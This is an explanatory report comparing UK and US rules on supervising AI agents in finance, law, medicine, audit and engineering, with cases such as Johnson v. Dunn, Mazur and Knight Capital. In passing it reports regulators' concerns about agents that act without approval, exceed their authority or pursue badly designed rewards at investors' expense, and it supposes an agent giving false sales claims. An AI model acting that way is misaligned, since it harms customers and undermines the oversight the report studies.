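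LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the guide mainly covers consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The briefing advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the guide's examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. The guide also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). A firm that rents all its AI agents from one supplier is an extreme case, since an outage at that supplier would stop most of the firm's work at once.

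The guide is not binding, but it will still affect firms. Before the guide appeared, Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted that its examples would influence supervisors' questions and become a reference point for boards and compliance teams. A manager who ignored a published example of poor practice would also find it harder to argue that a competent person would have done the same. On 24 November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for those who develop or deploy AI agents in finance. It is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

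### What FINRA requires of a broker-dealer

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker-dealer to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm must have written procedures, keep them up to date and name a registered principal for each type of business that needs a broker-dealer's licence. It must assign every registered person to a supervisor. A registered principal must review the firm's securities transactions and its correspondence with customers, and document these reviews in writing. The firm must also answer written complaints and review its businesses at least once a year.

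Principals do not have to read everything. A firm may choose which transactions and messages to review based on risk, and a principal may delegate much of the reading but remains responsible for it. The record must identify each message reviewed, the reviewer, the date of review and any action taken on a significant problem. Under FINRA's commentary on the rule, merely opening a message is not a sufficient review.

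An AI agent is not a registered person, so a firm could follow the wording of the requirement to assign supervisors without assigning one to any of its 400 agents. But the firm's procedures would be hard to call reasonable if nobody knew which principal was supervising which agent.

A small firm run by AI agents could violate two other provisions without realizing it. Rule 3110 generally bars supervisors from supervising their own activities. Firms too small to avoid this can use an exception, but must document why they need it. If the principal who writes an AI agent's sales instructions also reviews its sales, FINRA could reasonably see that as supervising oneself. A separate rule on communications generally requires a principal to approve a written message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If an AI agent writes a new answer for each investor, its messages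 probably don't need this approval, but an agent that pastes the same paragraph about a risky note into conversations with 26 retail investors in that period may have sent out unapproved sales material.

Rule 3120 requires the firm to designate one or more principals to test whether its supervisory procedures work and to amend them where they do not. At least once a year, the principals must report the results, including any significant exceptions, to senior management. If the firm had gross revenue of $200 million or more in the previous year, the report must also include details such as data on complaints and internal investigations. Like the UK thresholds, this one does not depend on headcount.

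Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance policies and supervisory procedures. The chief executive must have met the chief compliance officer in the previous 12 months to discuss those processes, and the firm must describe them in a report to its board and audit committee. The certification does not guarantee that nobody broke the law. One person may hold both posts if able to do both jobs, so the annual meeting could become a formality in a firm of three.

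Liability for poor supervision depends on a person's responsibilities, not just their title. FINRA said in a 2022 notice that it would charge a chief compliance officer under Rule 3110 only if the firm had given the officer supervisory responsibilities and he or she had failed to carry them out reasonably. In a firm of three, the compliance officer will almost certainly have such responsibilities. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing certain trading algorithms to register as securities traders. This requirement works well for strategies written by programmers but less well for those an AI agent revises overnight.

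### FINRA on AI agents

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, applies these rules to generative AI and has a new section on AI agents. The risks it identifies include agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. Another is badly designed rewards, which could lead an agent to pursue a goal at investors' expense.

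The chapter's advice on AI agents is tentative. Firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The advice on generative AI in general is more concrete. The chapter suggests storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people check regularly for errors. It adds that firms using such tools for supervision may need procedures covering the tools' reliability and accuracy.

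In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), FINRA executive Greg Ruppert sorts the AI agents used by member firms into six types: those that converse, write software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse and money laundering, automate processes, and execute trades. He points out that, unlike employees, AI agents lack tacit knowledge, and that they may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. Two of the types, fraud detection and surveillance, do supervisory work themselves, so a broker-dealer may have to supervise both the agents that serve its customers and the ones that check those agents.

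FINRA states that these observations create no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. A firm is not in breach merely because it ignored one of FINRA's suggestions, but it can still be in breach if it followed all of them. The observations do show what FINRA thinks can go wrong, so a principal who never considered whether an AI agent might exceed its authority could hardly claim in 2027 that the risk was unknown.

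The SEC has also held back from new rules. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required broker-dealers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. An older SEC rule already requires broker-dealers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block erroneous or oversized orders before they reach the market. The chief executive must certify those controls every year. The rule applies whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent generated the order.

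### One firm under both systems

Suppose the imaginary broker-dealer opens a second company in London, also with 3 people, 400 AI agents and 20,000 customer interactions a day. Neither regulator publishes a list of the records that would prove a firm supervises its AI agents well. The table lists some plausible ones and the point at which each becomes hard to produce.

| What the firm must show | London: reasonable steps | New York: FINRA rules | When it becomes hard |
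|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Statements of responsibilities | Procedures naming a principal for each type of business | AI agents pass work between areas, so no manager sees the whole case |
| What the AI agents may do | A written risk assessment and technical limits | Procedures tailored to the business | Instructions and tools change faster than the documents |
| That the system works | Tests before launch and in live use | Rule 3120 tests and yearly report | The supplier changes the model after the test |
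| That a person looked | Samples, with notes of what the reviewer found | A principal's written evidence of review | A signature covers conversations that nobody read |
| Why something happened | Logs that allow the manager to reconstruct a decision | Transaction records, prompts and outputs | The only explanation comes from the AI agent |
| That leaders took part | Minutes showing questions, decisions and follow-up | The chief executive's certificate under Rule 3130 and its supporting report | AI agents write the reports and the leaders sign them |

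The test record can go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose the London firm tests its AI sales agent in March, and the agent describes the risky note correctly every time. In April the supplier updates the underlying model, and the agent begins telling one customer in a thousand that the note is as safe as a bank deposit, which is false. The first complaint comes 15 working days after the update, when about 300 customers have heard the claim.

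The March test was genuine supervision, but it covered a system that the firm no longer uses. The FCA would want to know whether the sales director had arranged for the supplier to announce updates and for someone to repeat the test after each one. In New York, a single annual test might satisfy the wording of Rule 3120, but it would be hard to defend as part of a reasonably designed system if the model changed every month.

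Sampling could have found the problem sooner, depending on how the principal chose the conversations. A principal who reads 20 a day at random has about a one in four chance of seeing at least one false claim in those 15 days. Reading 100 a day raises the chance to nearly four in five, but at two minutes each that takes more than three hours a day. If 200 conversations a day mention the note and one in ten of those contains the false claim, a principal who reads 20 of them at random has nearly a 90% chance of finding it on the first day. Both regulators allow firms to concentrate on the greatest risks, and a manager who did so after each update would have a much better defence than one who read more conversations at random. However, targeted sampling works only if somebody has already thought of the note as a risk.

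A firm can more easily record what an AI agent did than why it did it. The firm can store every prompt, message and order, and FINRA recommends much of this. But if a manager asks the AI agent why it called the note safe, the answer is just another output, which may be plausible but wrong. A better record would let an investigator rerun the conversation with the same model, instructions and documents. The firm may not be able to provide this if the supplier has retired that version of the model, so its contract should cover access to old versions.

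The firm's duties regarding messages between its AI agents are less clear. Rule 3110 requires procedures for reviewing certain internal communications, but its drafters had employees' emails in mind. If a research agent sends a sales agent a message describing the note as low-risk, that message may be the best evidence of where the error began. The firm can store millions of such messages cheaply, but three people could read only a tiny fraction of them.

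The chief executive's certificate will be the easiest of these documents to produce and may be the least informative. An AI agent can draft the procedures, run the tests, summarise the results and prepare the certificate in an afternoon. A chief executive who signs it without examining any failed tests has completed the form but has little evidence that the processes exist outside the paperwork. The UK has no equivalent annual certificate covering the whole firm, so a manager there must rely on ordinary records of what he or she asked and did, which take longer to assemble but are harder to fake with a template.

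### Flexible for firms, uncertain for managers

Defenders of the regulators' approach point out that neither system ever expected managers to do everything themselves. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* argues that the UK regime already accommodates delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. Banks have long used mathematical models to set prices and measure risk while keeping a named person responsible for each model. A detailed rule about today's AI agents could also be out of date before it took effect.

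The comparison with banks is weaker for small firms. At a large bank, specialists who did not build the model usually check it, and a manager can rely on their work as well as on the model. The three people in London have no such specialists unless they pay for outside ones. Mills accepts that the governance of smaller firms will have to evolve, but the Review does not say how much independent checking a firm of three should buy.

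Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers had called on the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings. CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that respondents wanted no AI-specific rule changes, though the meaning of reasonable steps remains unsettled. The two positions are easier to reconcile given who bears the risk. A firm gains from a flexible standard because it can automate more, but its senior manager may have to pay personally for misjudging what it requires, since FCA rules forbid the firm to pay the fine or anyone to insure against it.

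Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the October guide does little to clarify what the regulator expects. The risk of enforcement seems to be growing. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* cites lawyers who expect the FCA to act on failings it has found in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Few published cases show how the FCA applies the reasonable-steps test to any kind of technology, so managers cannot learn much from precedent.

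More detail would also have drawbacks. Some members of the industry body TheCityUK want worked examples, while others fear that these would become rules in practice, according to its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. The fear is reasonable, given how Ropes & Gray expect supervisors to use the October guide. A small firm might copy an example meant for a large bank, or keep a human approver because the example had one, even if the approver could no longer read what they were approving.

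The critics have the stronger case where people only observe. A manager who reviews an AI system's recommendation before deciding can apply the existing guidance fairly easily. But for someone observing 20,000 interactions a day, the guidance does not specify how soon to retest after an update, how many conversations to sample or when to suspend an AI agent that is usually right. The FCA could answer those questions with examples for firms of different sizes, without changing the legal test. FINRA could do the same for Rule 3110, under which principals must make the same choices with no more guidance.

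## What must lawyers, doctors, auditors and engineers do themselves?

Professional licences belong to individuals, and the duties that come with them usually apply to a particular document, diagnosis or drawing. A lawyer who files a brief must be able to vouch for every citation in it, whereas a registered principal at a broker-dealer may read only a sample of what an AI agent tells customers.

Professionals can supervise work they did not do themselves in two ways. Under item review, they examine each piece of work before it goes out. Under process control, they design the process that produces the work, test it, sample the results and handle unusual cases personally. Item review takes more human time with every extra piece of work, while one person can in principle control a process that produces ten pieces a day or ten thousand. How far an agent-run firm can grow without hiring therefore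 depends on which method its profession accepts.

### The American rules on supervising lawyers and their assistants

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them, as nearly all have in some form. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers everyone else who helps lawyers. Both require a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to set up measures that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct. A lawyer who directly supervises someone must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that person's conduct meets professional standards.

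A supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's misconduct only if he or she ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to take reasonable action. The third condition applies to managers as well as direct supervisors.

Rule 5.3 refers to a "nonlawyer" and to "the person's conduct", so, like the securities statute, it is hard to apply to software. The ABA reduced this difficulty in 2012, when it changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" and added commentary on outside services such as document management and online storage. A lawyer who rents an AI agent is at least using an outside service.

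The ABA's ethics committee applied both rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff receive training and comply with their professional obligations. *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, a guide from the legal-software vendor Vaquill AI, says the opinion extends these duties to AI providers but does not describe the software itself as a nonlawyer assistant. Ethics opinions in Florida and Texas do make that comparison. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that Opinion 512 is not binding, though a disciplinary authority may still find it persuasive.

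The opinion allows some process control. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer tests a tool that summarises contracts on a small set of documents and finds the summaries accurate when checked against the originals. That lawyer does not necessarily have to review every later document by hand. But lawyers must review everything they submit to a court, and they must not rely solely on AI for tasks that call for professional judgement.

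The committee set no standard for the test, and a test that finds no mistakes can still miss many. Suppose a firm has 10,000 leases to summarise, checks 200 summaries and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 150 wrong summaries. That may be tolerable if the client wants a rough picture of its rents, but not if a missed clause could lead it to lose a building.

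Some states have stricter rules on client consent. Vaquill AI reports that North Carolina's ethics opinion treats delegating a substantive task to AI like outsourcing it, so the lawyer must get the client's informed consent first.

### Lawyers punished for citations they did not write

Courts can themselves sanction the lawyers who appear before them, and they have done so more visibly than disciplinary bodies have enforced Rules 5.1 and 5.3. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to two motions that a colleague had drafted. He did not check the citations, and the cases either did not exist or did not support the motions. William Lunsford, a leader of the practice group, had not added the citations, but his name was on the motions and he had not checked the citations either. The judge publicly reprimanded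 all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar.

She did not sanction the firm, which she found had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. The firm's AI policy, a form of process control, protected the firm but not the lawyer whose name was on the document.

A federal court in Wyoming took a similar view in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025). One lawyer used his firm's AI tool to draft a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The court fined him $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case. It also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for letting their signatures go on the motion without reading it. A lawyer who signs a court paper certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that he or she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis, and the court held that the lawyer cannot delegate this duty.

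According to CMS's *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur*, the English Divisional Court's judgment in *Ayinde* makes partners and managers responsible for ensuring that everyone who provides legal services understands their duties when using AI.

California has now put item review of citations into a statute. Its governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and according to Vaquill AI it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a responsible attorney must have "personally verified" every citation in a paper filed in court. Lawyers must also tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document. If a party asks for sanctions over a false citation, the firm will normally share responsibility with its lawyers, so a good policy may protect a firm less than Butler Snow's policy protected it.

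Another clause could affect agent-run law firms more: "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The Act does not define "delegate", and Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) questioned the word's meaning while the bill was still pending. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* doubted that the ban would bring the major change some commentators expected. The rest of the section supports that doubt, because it requires only "reasonable steps" to verify AI output, which implies that lawyers will keep using AI. The ban probably applies to a firm whose AI agents advise clients while its only lawyer looks after the accounts. In cases between these, a court would have to decide how much control a lawyer can give up before they have delegated the practice of law.

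### Who is conducting the litigation?

The English courts have recently answered a similar question about people. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only an authorised person, such as a solicitor, may "carry on the conduct of litigation", and anyone else who does so commits a crime. In the leading case, a law firm instructed a second firm to recover more than £50,000 in unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. According to Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment*, the clients discovered that the man handling the claim, the second firm's head of commercial litigation, had no practising certificate.

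In September 2025, the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Working for an authorised firm did not entitle them to do so (Glassey, 2026, *Court Of Appeal Confirms Unauthorised Individuals Can Lawfully Perform Tasks*). Firms that used unqualified staff to run thousands of small claims had reason to fear that their ordinary practice was criminal. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, whose members do much of this work, appealed.

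The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. Sir Colin Birss divided the statutory phrase in two. "Conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, such as issuing a claim, while "carry on" refers to directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. A clerk may therefore issue the claim, while the solicitor who directs the clerk carries on the litigation. Solicitors had delegated in this way since Victorian times, and Birss concluded that Parliament had not meant to stop them in 2007.

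The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor had to approve the documents before every claim, even if a deadline was about to pass and the solicitor could not be reached. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) suggested an exception for simple debt claims with rigorous controls, and the Law Society adopted it. The court held that the Act did not require this degree of prior approval. Some work needs approval in advance, but for routine work it may be enough to hold regular meetings with staff and check a sample of their work. Brick Court Chambers add that staff do not need express instructions in each case.

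Some early commentary on the ruling relies on wording that the court later revised. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) concluded from Lady Justice Andrews's judgment that both the solicitor and the assistant commit an offence if the supervision is not real. The passage it quoted made delegation lawful "provided" the solicitor had appropriate arrangements, but the court's revised summary requires those arrangements "as a matter of regulation". Patchy supervision therefore seems to be a disciplinary matter rather than a crime. A solicitor who exercises no control at all is at greater risk of committing an offence, because no authorised person would then be carrying on the litigation.

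The judgment concerns human assistants, and the offence applies to a "person". After the High Court ruling, Philip Young, who founded the AI-based law firm Garfield.Law, argued in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that his software could not conduct litigation because it was not a person. Software cannot commit the offence, but somebody must still be conducting the case. On the Court of Appeal's reading, that is whoever directs the tasks and takes responsibility for them. If a solicitor does so, an AI agent that issues claims should be no more of a legal problem than a clerk. Without a qualified person in that role, prosecutors could pursue the company that runs the agent.

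A company that sells an AI agent directly to people who represent themselves in court is in a weaker position, because they have no right to delegate the conduct of their case to an unauthorised third party. The court treated the line between merely mechanical help and assuming responsibility for the litigation as a question of fact and degree. An AI agent that chooses what to plead and when to settle would be hard to describe as mechanical.

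### What the English regulator accepts as supervision

The Court of Appeal left the details of supervision to the regulators. The SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance, updated in June 2026, explicitly allows a solicitor either to allocate tasks one by one or to set up a process with a clear scheme of delegation that requires staff to escalate anything non-standard. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* notes that the guidance recognises structured processes alongside direct oversight of files.

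In one SRA example, a single solicitor is responsible for three legal executives and five paralegals who handle low-value road accident claims. The solicitor writes and controls all the standard documents, meets the executives weekly, and reviews data on caseloads, settlements and complaints. Staff may draft letters instructing medical experts, but only the solicitor decides whether an expert's report is adequate and whether it helps the client.

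The guidance is stricter when mistakes could do serious harm. In another illustration, junior staff do a large volume of high-risk work, and the firm checks only a small sample because nobody could read every file. The SRA would not regard this as effective supervision. A firm whose business model depends on junior staff doing such work should pay for enough supervisors. An agent-run firm could expect the SRA to reach the same conclusion if it argued that its AI agents produced too much to read.

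Even in low-risk work, the sample must include files that the person under supervision has not raised with the supervisor. This condition is also well suited to supervising AI agents. For example, Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, could not have flagged the attendance policy it had forgotten.

The guidance uses a fictional conveyancing firm to show how process control can fail. Six paralegals used a template to advise buyers on a developer's leases. The developer changed its standard terms, but nobody updated the template, and the paralegals did not know they were supposed to read the leases as well. The partner in charge did not check samples of their work or investigate the first complaints, so buyers received wrong advice for more than five years. The penalty in the example is £15,000. Software using the same outdated template would have given the same wrong advice to many more buyers.

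The guidance covers AI only briefly. AI output must receive "appropriate human review", and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. Other parts assume that the supervisee is human. For example, supervision should always include some direct discussion between supervisor and supervisee, which has no obvious equivalent with software. The only fixed number in the rules is a minimum of one person to supervise the firm's regulated work, who must have practised as a lawyer for at least three years and may come from outside the firm. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) advises firms with many unqualified staff per solicitor to review their operating models as a priority. A firm with one solicitor and hundreds of AI agents has a more extreme ratio than any of these firms.

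### Garfield.Law

The SRA had already authorised such a business, Garfield.Law, before the *Mazur* litigation reached the High Court. Garfield.Law helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) reported the approval in May 2025. Young told Legal Futures that the process had taken eight months (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*).

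The SRA described Garfield as the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised, but also as "not autonomous". The client must approve each step before the software takes it. The system may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. The firm had to show how it would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, and it agreed to closer oversight of claims just after launch. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. A government document, *AI Growth Lab case studies*, adds that the regulator agreed monitoring arrangements to follow how the business and its software worked in practice.

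Client approval is a limited safeguard, because a builder who is owed £4,500 can confirm the amount but will not usually know whether the claim form leaves out a legal argument. A solicitor's check matters more, and Young says that a solicitor checks every document before it goes out. At the time, Young was that solicitor, and he said he would recruit more if there were too many documents for him to check.

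Garfield, an AI-powered law firm, has not yet shown that one solicitor can supervise a large automated practice. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports that clients have started more than 600 claims and that the firm recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. If the claims arrived over the same period, there were about a dozen a week, few enough for one solicitor to read. According to Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory*, a barrister argued the case at the final hearing in that victory, over £7,000 in unpaid fees.

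Young has a plausible plan for growth. He says 70% to 80% of letters demanding payment settle the matter before any court claim, and letters at that stage fall outside the "conduct of litigation". He intends to add automated checks on these letters, in addition to human oversight. Defended claims take the longest to review, but by his figures they make up only 2% to 5% of cases. After the Court of Appeal's ruling, he could probably review only a sample of routine claims too, if the SRA agreed.

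A test for a Channel 4 documentary suggests that sampling should look for missing information as well as false statements. Garfield prepared a claim in under ten minutes for £100 plus tax, while a trainee solicitor took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which was which, preferred the trainee's version because it contained more information. She thought Garfield's was "a good attempt" but that a judge would have to ask quite a few questions.

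### Decisions reserved for doctors

American medicine relies more on item-by-item review, because state licensing laws generally reserve diagnosis, treatment and prescribing for licensed clinicians. A pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of someone licensed to prescribe it, although Utah is testing limited exceptions for AI.

Several states have added rules about AI. Since January 2025, health insurers in California may not let software refuse, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another competent licensed professional must make that decision. Insurers may still automate approvals, so the amount of human work depends on how many requests they want to turn down. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with clients, and requires a licensed professional to review and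 approve any treatment plan that AI generates.

Medicine also uses process control, but a regulator, rather than the treating doctor, is the main judge of the process. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. In the trial behind the decision, it missed roughly one in eight patients who had the disease at the level it was meant to detect. The agency accepted that error rate for one narrow task. Depending on the result, the software refers patients to a specialist or tells them to return for another test. An AI agent that talks to patients about any symptom has no comparably narrow task to test.

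State bans on the corporate practice of medicine limit who can own and operate an agent-run clinic. Many states, including California, do not allow ordinary companies to practise medicine or, with exceptions, to employ doctors to do it. Investors commonly get around this by setting up a management company that supplies premises, staff and software to a practice that doctors own. The management company may handle billing and appointments, but the doctors must make the clinical decisions.

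California's medical board says those decisions include which tests a patient needs, when to refer the patient, and how many patients a doctor must see in a given time. The last matters most to a clinic built around AI agents. Suppose a management company's AI agents interview patients and propose treatment, and its contract requires the clinic's only doctor to approve 300 cases in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. Even if she signs every one, the company has made a decision that was hers to make, and the board could treat that as practising medicine without a licence. If the doctor owns the clinic and sets that pace herself, the ban does not apply in the same way, though she could still face discipline or a malpractice claim.

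### The audit partner and the firm's quality system

US rules on the audit of public companies require both item review and process control. Under AS 1201, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the engagement partner has primary responsibility for the audit and must supervise the team's work. The partner must tell team members what to do and why, direct them to report significant issues, and review their work to see whether they did it, documented it and reached conclusions the evidence supports. Other team members can help with this supervision, but the partner remains responsible. How closely the partner must supervise depends on the company, the task, the risk of a material misstatement and each team member's skill.

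AS 1201, the auditing standard on supervision, assumes that the team consists of people. An AI agent that tests 50,000 invoices is not a team member in that sense, so the partner cannot treat it like a junior accountant with a known record. The partner is still responsible for the whole engagement, including work done with software. A separate documentation standard requires the file to show who performed the work, who reviewed it and when. A file that listed AI agents as both performer and reviewer would not show the human supervision that AS 1201 requires.

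Before the firm can issue its report, a second person, the engagement quality reviewer, must evaluate the team's significant judgements and approve the release. An audit firm run by AI agents would therefore need at least two qualified people for each public-company audit, though it could hire the reviewer from outside.

QC 1000, a newer standard, requires a firm to identify what could go wrong with the quality of its audits, design responses, monitor whether they work and fix deficiencies. The firm must evaluate its quality control system every year and report the result to the PCAOB, with certifications from its chief executive and the person who runs the system. In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed the effective date by a year, to 15 December 2026.

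The new standard adds to AS 1201, so an engagement partner must still review the work on each audit, even if the firm has an excellent system for testing its AI agents. A partner's careful review also does not excuse a firm that never tested its software. Of the four professions, audit separates these two duties most clearly, and it gives them to different people.

### Responsible charge in engineering

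In the United States, a licensed engineer must usually seal plans for buildings, bridges and similar works before the authorities will accept them. Engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which a model law that many states base their rules on defines as direct control and personal supervision. Assistants may do calculations and drawings, but the engineer must make the engineering decisions or direct those who make them.

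Responsible charge of engineering work is a stricter standard than item review. The National Society of Professional Engineers says in its policy on responsible charge that the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion. Reviewing the drawings afterwards, without involvement in the design, does not qualify. The requirement is meant to prevent "plan stamping", in which an engineer sells a seal to someone without a licence.

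The society's ethics board applied the idea to AI in a 2024 opinion. An engineer had used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and had reviewed the plans only at a high level. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had not maintained responsible charge. Its opinions are advisory, but the reasoning poses a problem for agent-run firms because it implies that an engineer who sees only the finished design has not maintained responsible charge, even if every dimension is correct.

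Engineers who design products for their employer, such as a car maker, often don't need a licence. The manufacturer relies on testing and quality systems, which work much like process control, and may be liable if the product is defective. An agent-run engineering firm might therefore find it easier to design a pump for sale than a bridge for a county.

### Can control of a process satisfy a rule written for review?

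The answer depends on what the rule requires of the professional.

| Work | What the rule requires | Is process control enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries by a US lawyer | An appropriate degree of verification | Often, if the lawyer has tested the tool |
| Citations in Californian court papers from 2027 | Personal verification by a responsible attorney | No |
| A routine debt claim in England | Direction, control and responsibility | Yes, with sampling and escalation |
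| An insurer's refusal of care in California | A decision by a licensed professional | No |
| The audit of a US public company | The partner's review and a sound quality system | No, the firm needs both |
| Sealed engineering plans in the US | Direct control and personal supervision | Only if the engineer made or directed the design decisions |

Process control works best where the professional has made the important decisions in advance. Suppose one engineer runs a firm that sells foundation designs for small houses, and its AI agents produce 40 a day. If she has written the design rules herself, including the permitted soils, the loads and the safety margins, software that applies them is carrying out her decisions. She can explain any drawing by pointing to the rule behind it. If she also spends 12 minutes on each site's data and plan, which fills an eight-hour day, she has a reasonable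 claim to responsible charge.

Suppose an engineer lets AI agents choose how to support each house. She could test them on 500 past projects and find that they perform better than most engineers. Those results would be good evidence of reliability and might satisfy a rule that requires reasonable efforts. But they would not satisfy a rule that only a licensed person may decide how to support a house, because the AI agents would have made that decision. To comply, a firm may have to restrict the agents' ability to plan their own steps, which is largely why they are useful.

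Supporters of process control can fairly object that under item review, people often don't really check each item. At Butler Snow, three lawyers were involved in the motions and none of them checked the citations. A tired reviewer with 300 documents may catch fewer mistakes than a well-tested system. The argument for item review is that it makes a particular person answerable for each document, which gives that person a strong reason to slow down. That incentive works only if the reviewer is free to slow down, and the Californian rule against setting a doctor's pace protects that freedom more directly than anything in the rules for lawyers.

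California's courts may soon have to decide how much work a lawyer must do to verify each citation. If an agent-run law firm files 40 papers a day with 15 citations each, its lawyers must verify 600 citations. If opening each case and checking that it supports the argument takes three minutes, the firm needs 30 hours of review a day, or about four lawyers. If lawyers may instead spend ten seconds checking that a database lists each case, the review takes 100 minutes. An earlier version of the bill required the attorney to have "read and verified" each citation, but the final Act says only "verified". The firm could therefore argue that the quicker check is enough, though it doesn't show that a case supports the point for which the lawyer cites it.

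## What have regulators punished when automated work went unsupervised?

Long before AI agents existed, regulators were punishing firms for leaving automated work unsupervised. Most of the cases come from finance and involve conventional software. In most of them, regulators penalized the firm rather than the person in charge. None concerns a firm run mostly by AI agents. The closest case is from April 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reprimanded a drug maker that had used AI agents to write its production documents.

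### Warnings that nobody read

Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer, used a program called SMARS to split share orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS sent millions of unintended orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the error began with a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that stopped the function once an order was complete, and did not retest what remained. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders reaching the eighth server triggered the old code, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

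Only 212 customer orders went through that code. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions.

Between about 8.01 that morning and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. The SEC pointed out that the emails had given the firm a chance to fix the problem before trading began.

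After the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and no automatic control stopped the orders when the position passed it. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading, and made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. In the Mills Review's terms, these employees were observers, but they had no quick way to intervene.

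The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, which requires automatic controls on orders. The SEC said that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. It also faulted the annual certificate, in which the chief executive stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule but not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant. The SEC brought the case only against the firm and did not penalize the chief executive.

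The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. A firm that bears the losses from its own errors has a strong reason to supervise its software even without a regulator, so fines matter more when customers or other outsiders bear the losses.

Knight also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. An agent-run firm would make the same mistake if it corrected one AI agent's instructions after an error and never checked the other 399.

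Employees can also overlook real alerts. FINRA (2024) fined Merrill Lynch and an affiliate, BofA Securities, which used automated systems to detect patterns of manipulative trading. Nobody had reviewed the alerts for three of those patterns. The firms discovered this only when they responded to a regulator's inquiry, although they should have noticed it sooner from their own test results. They paid $3 million in total for this and other gaps in their surveillance.

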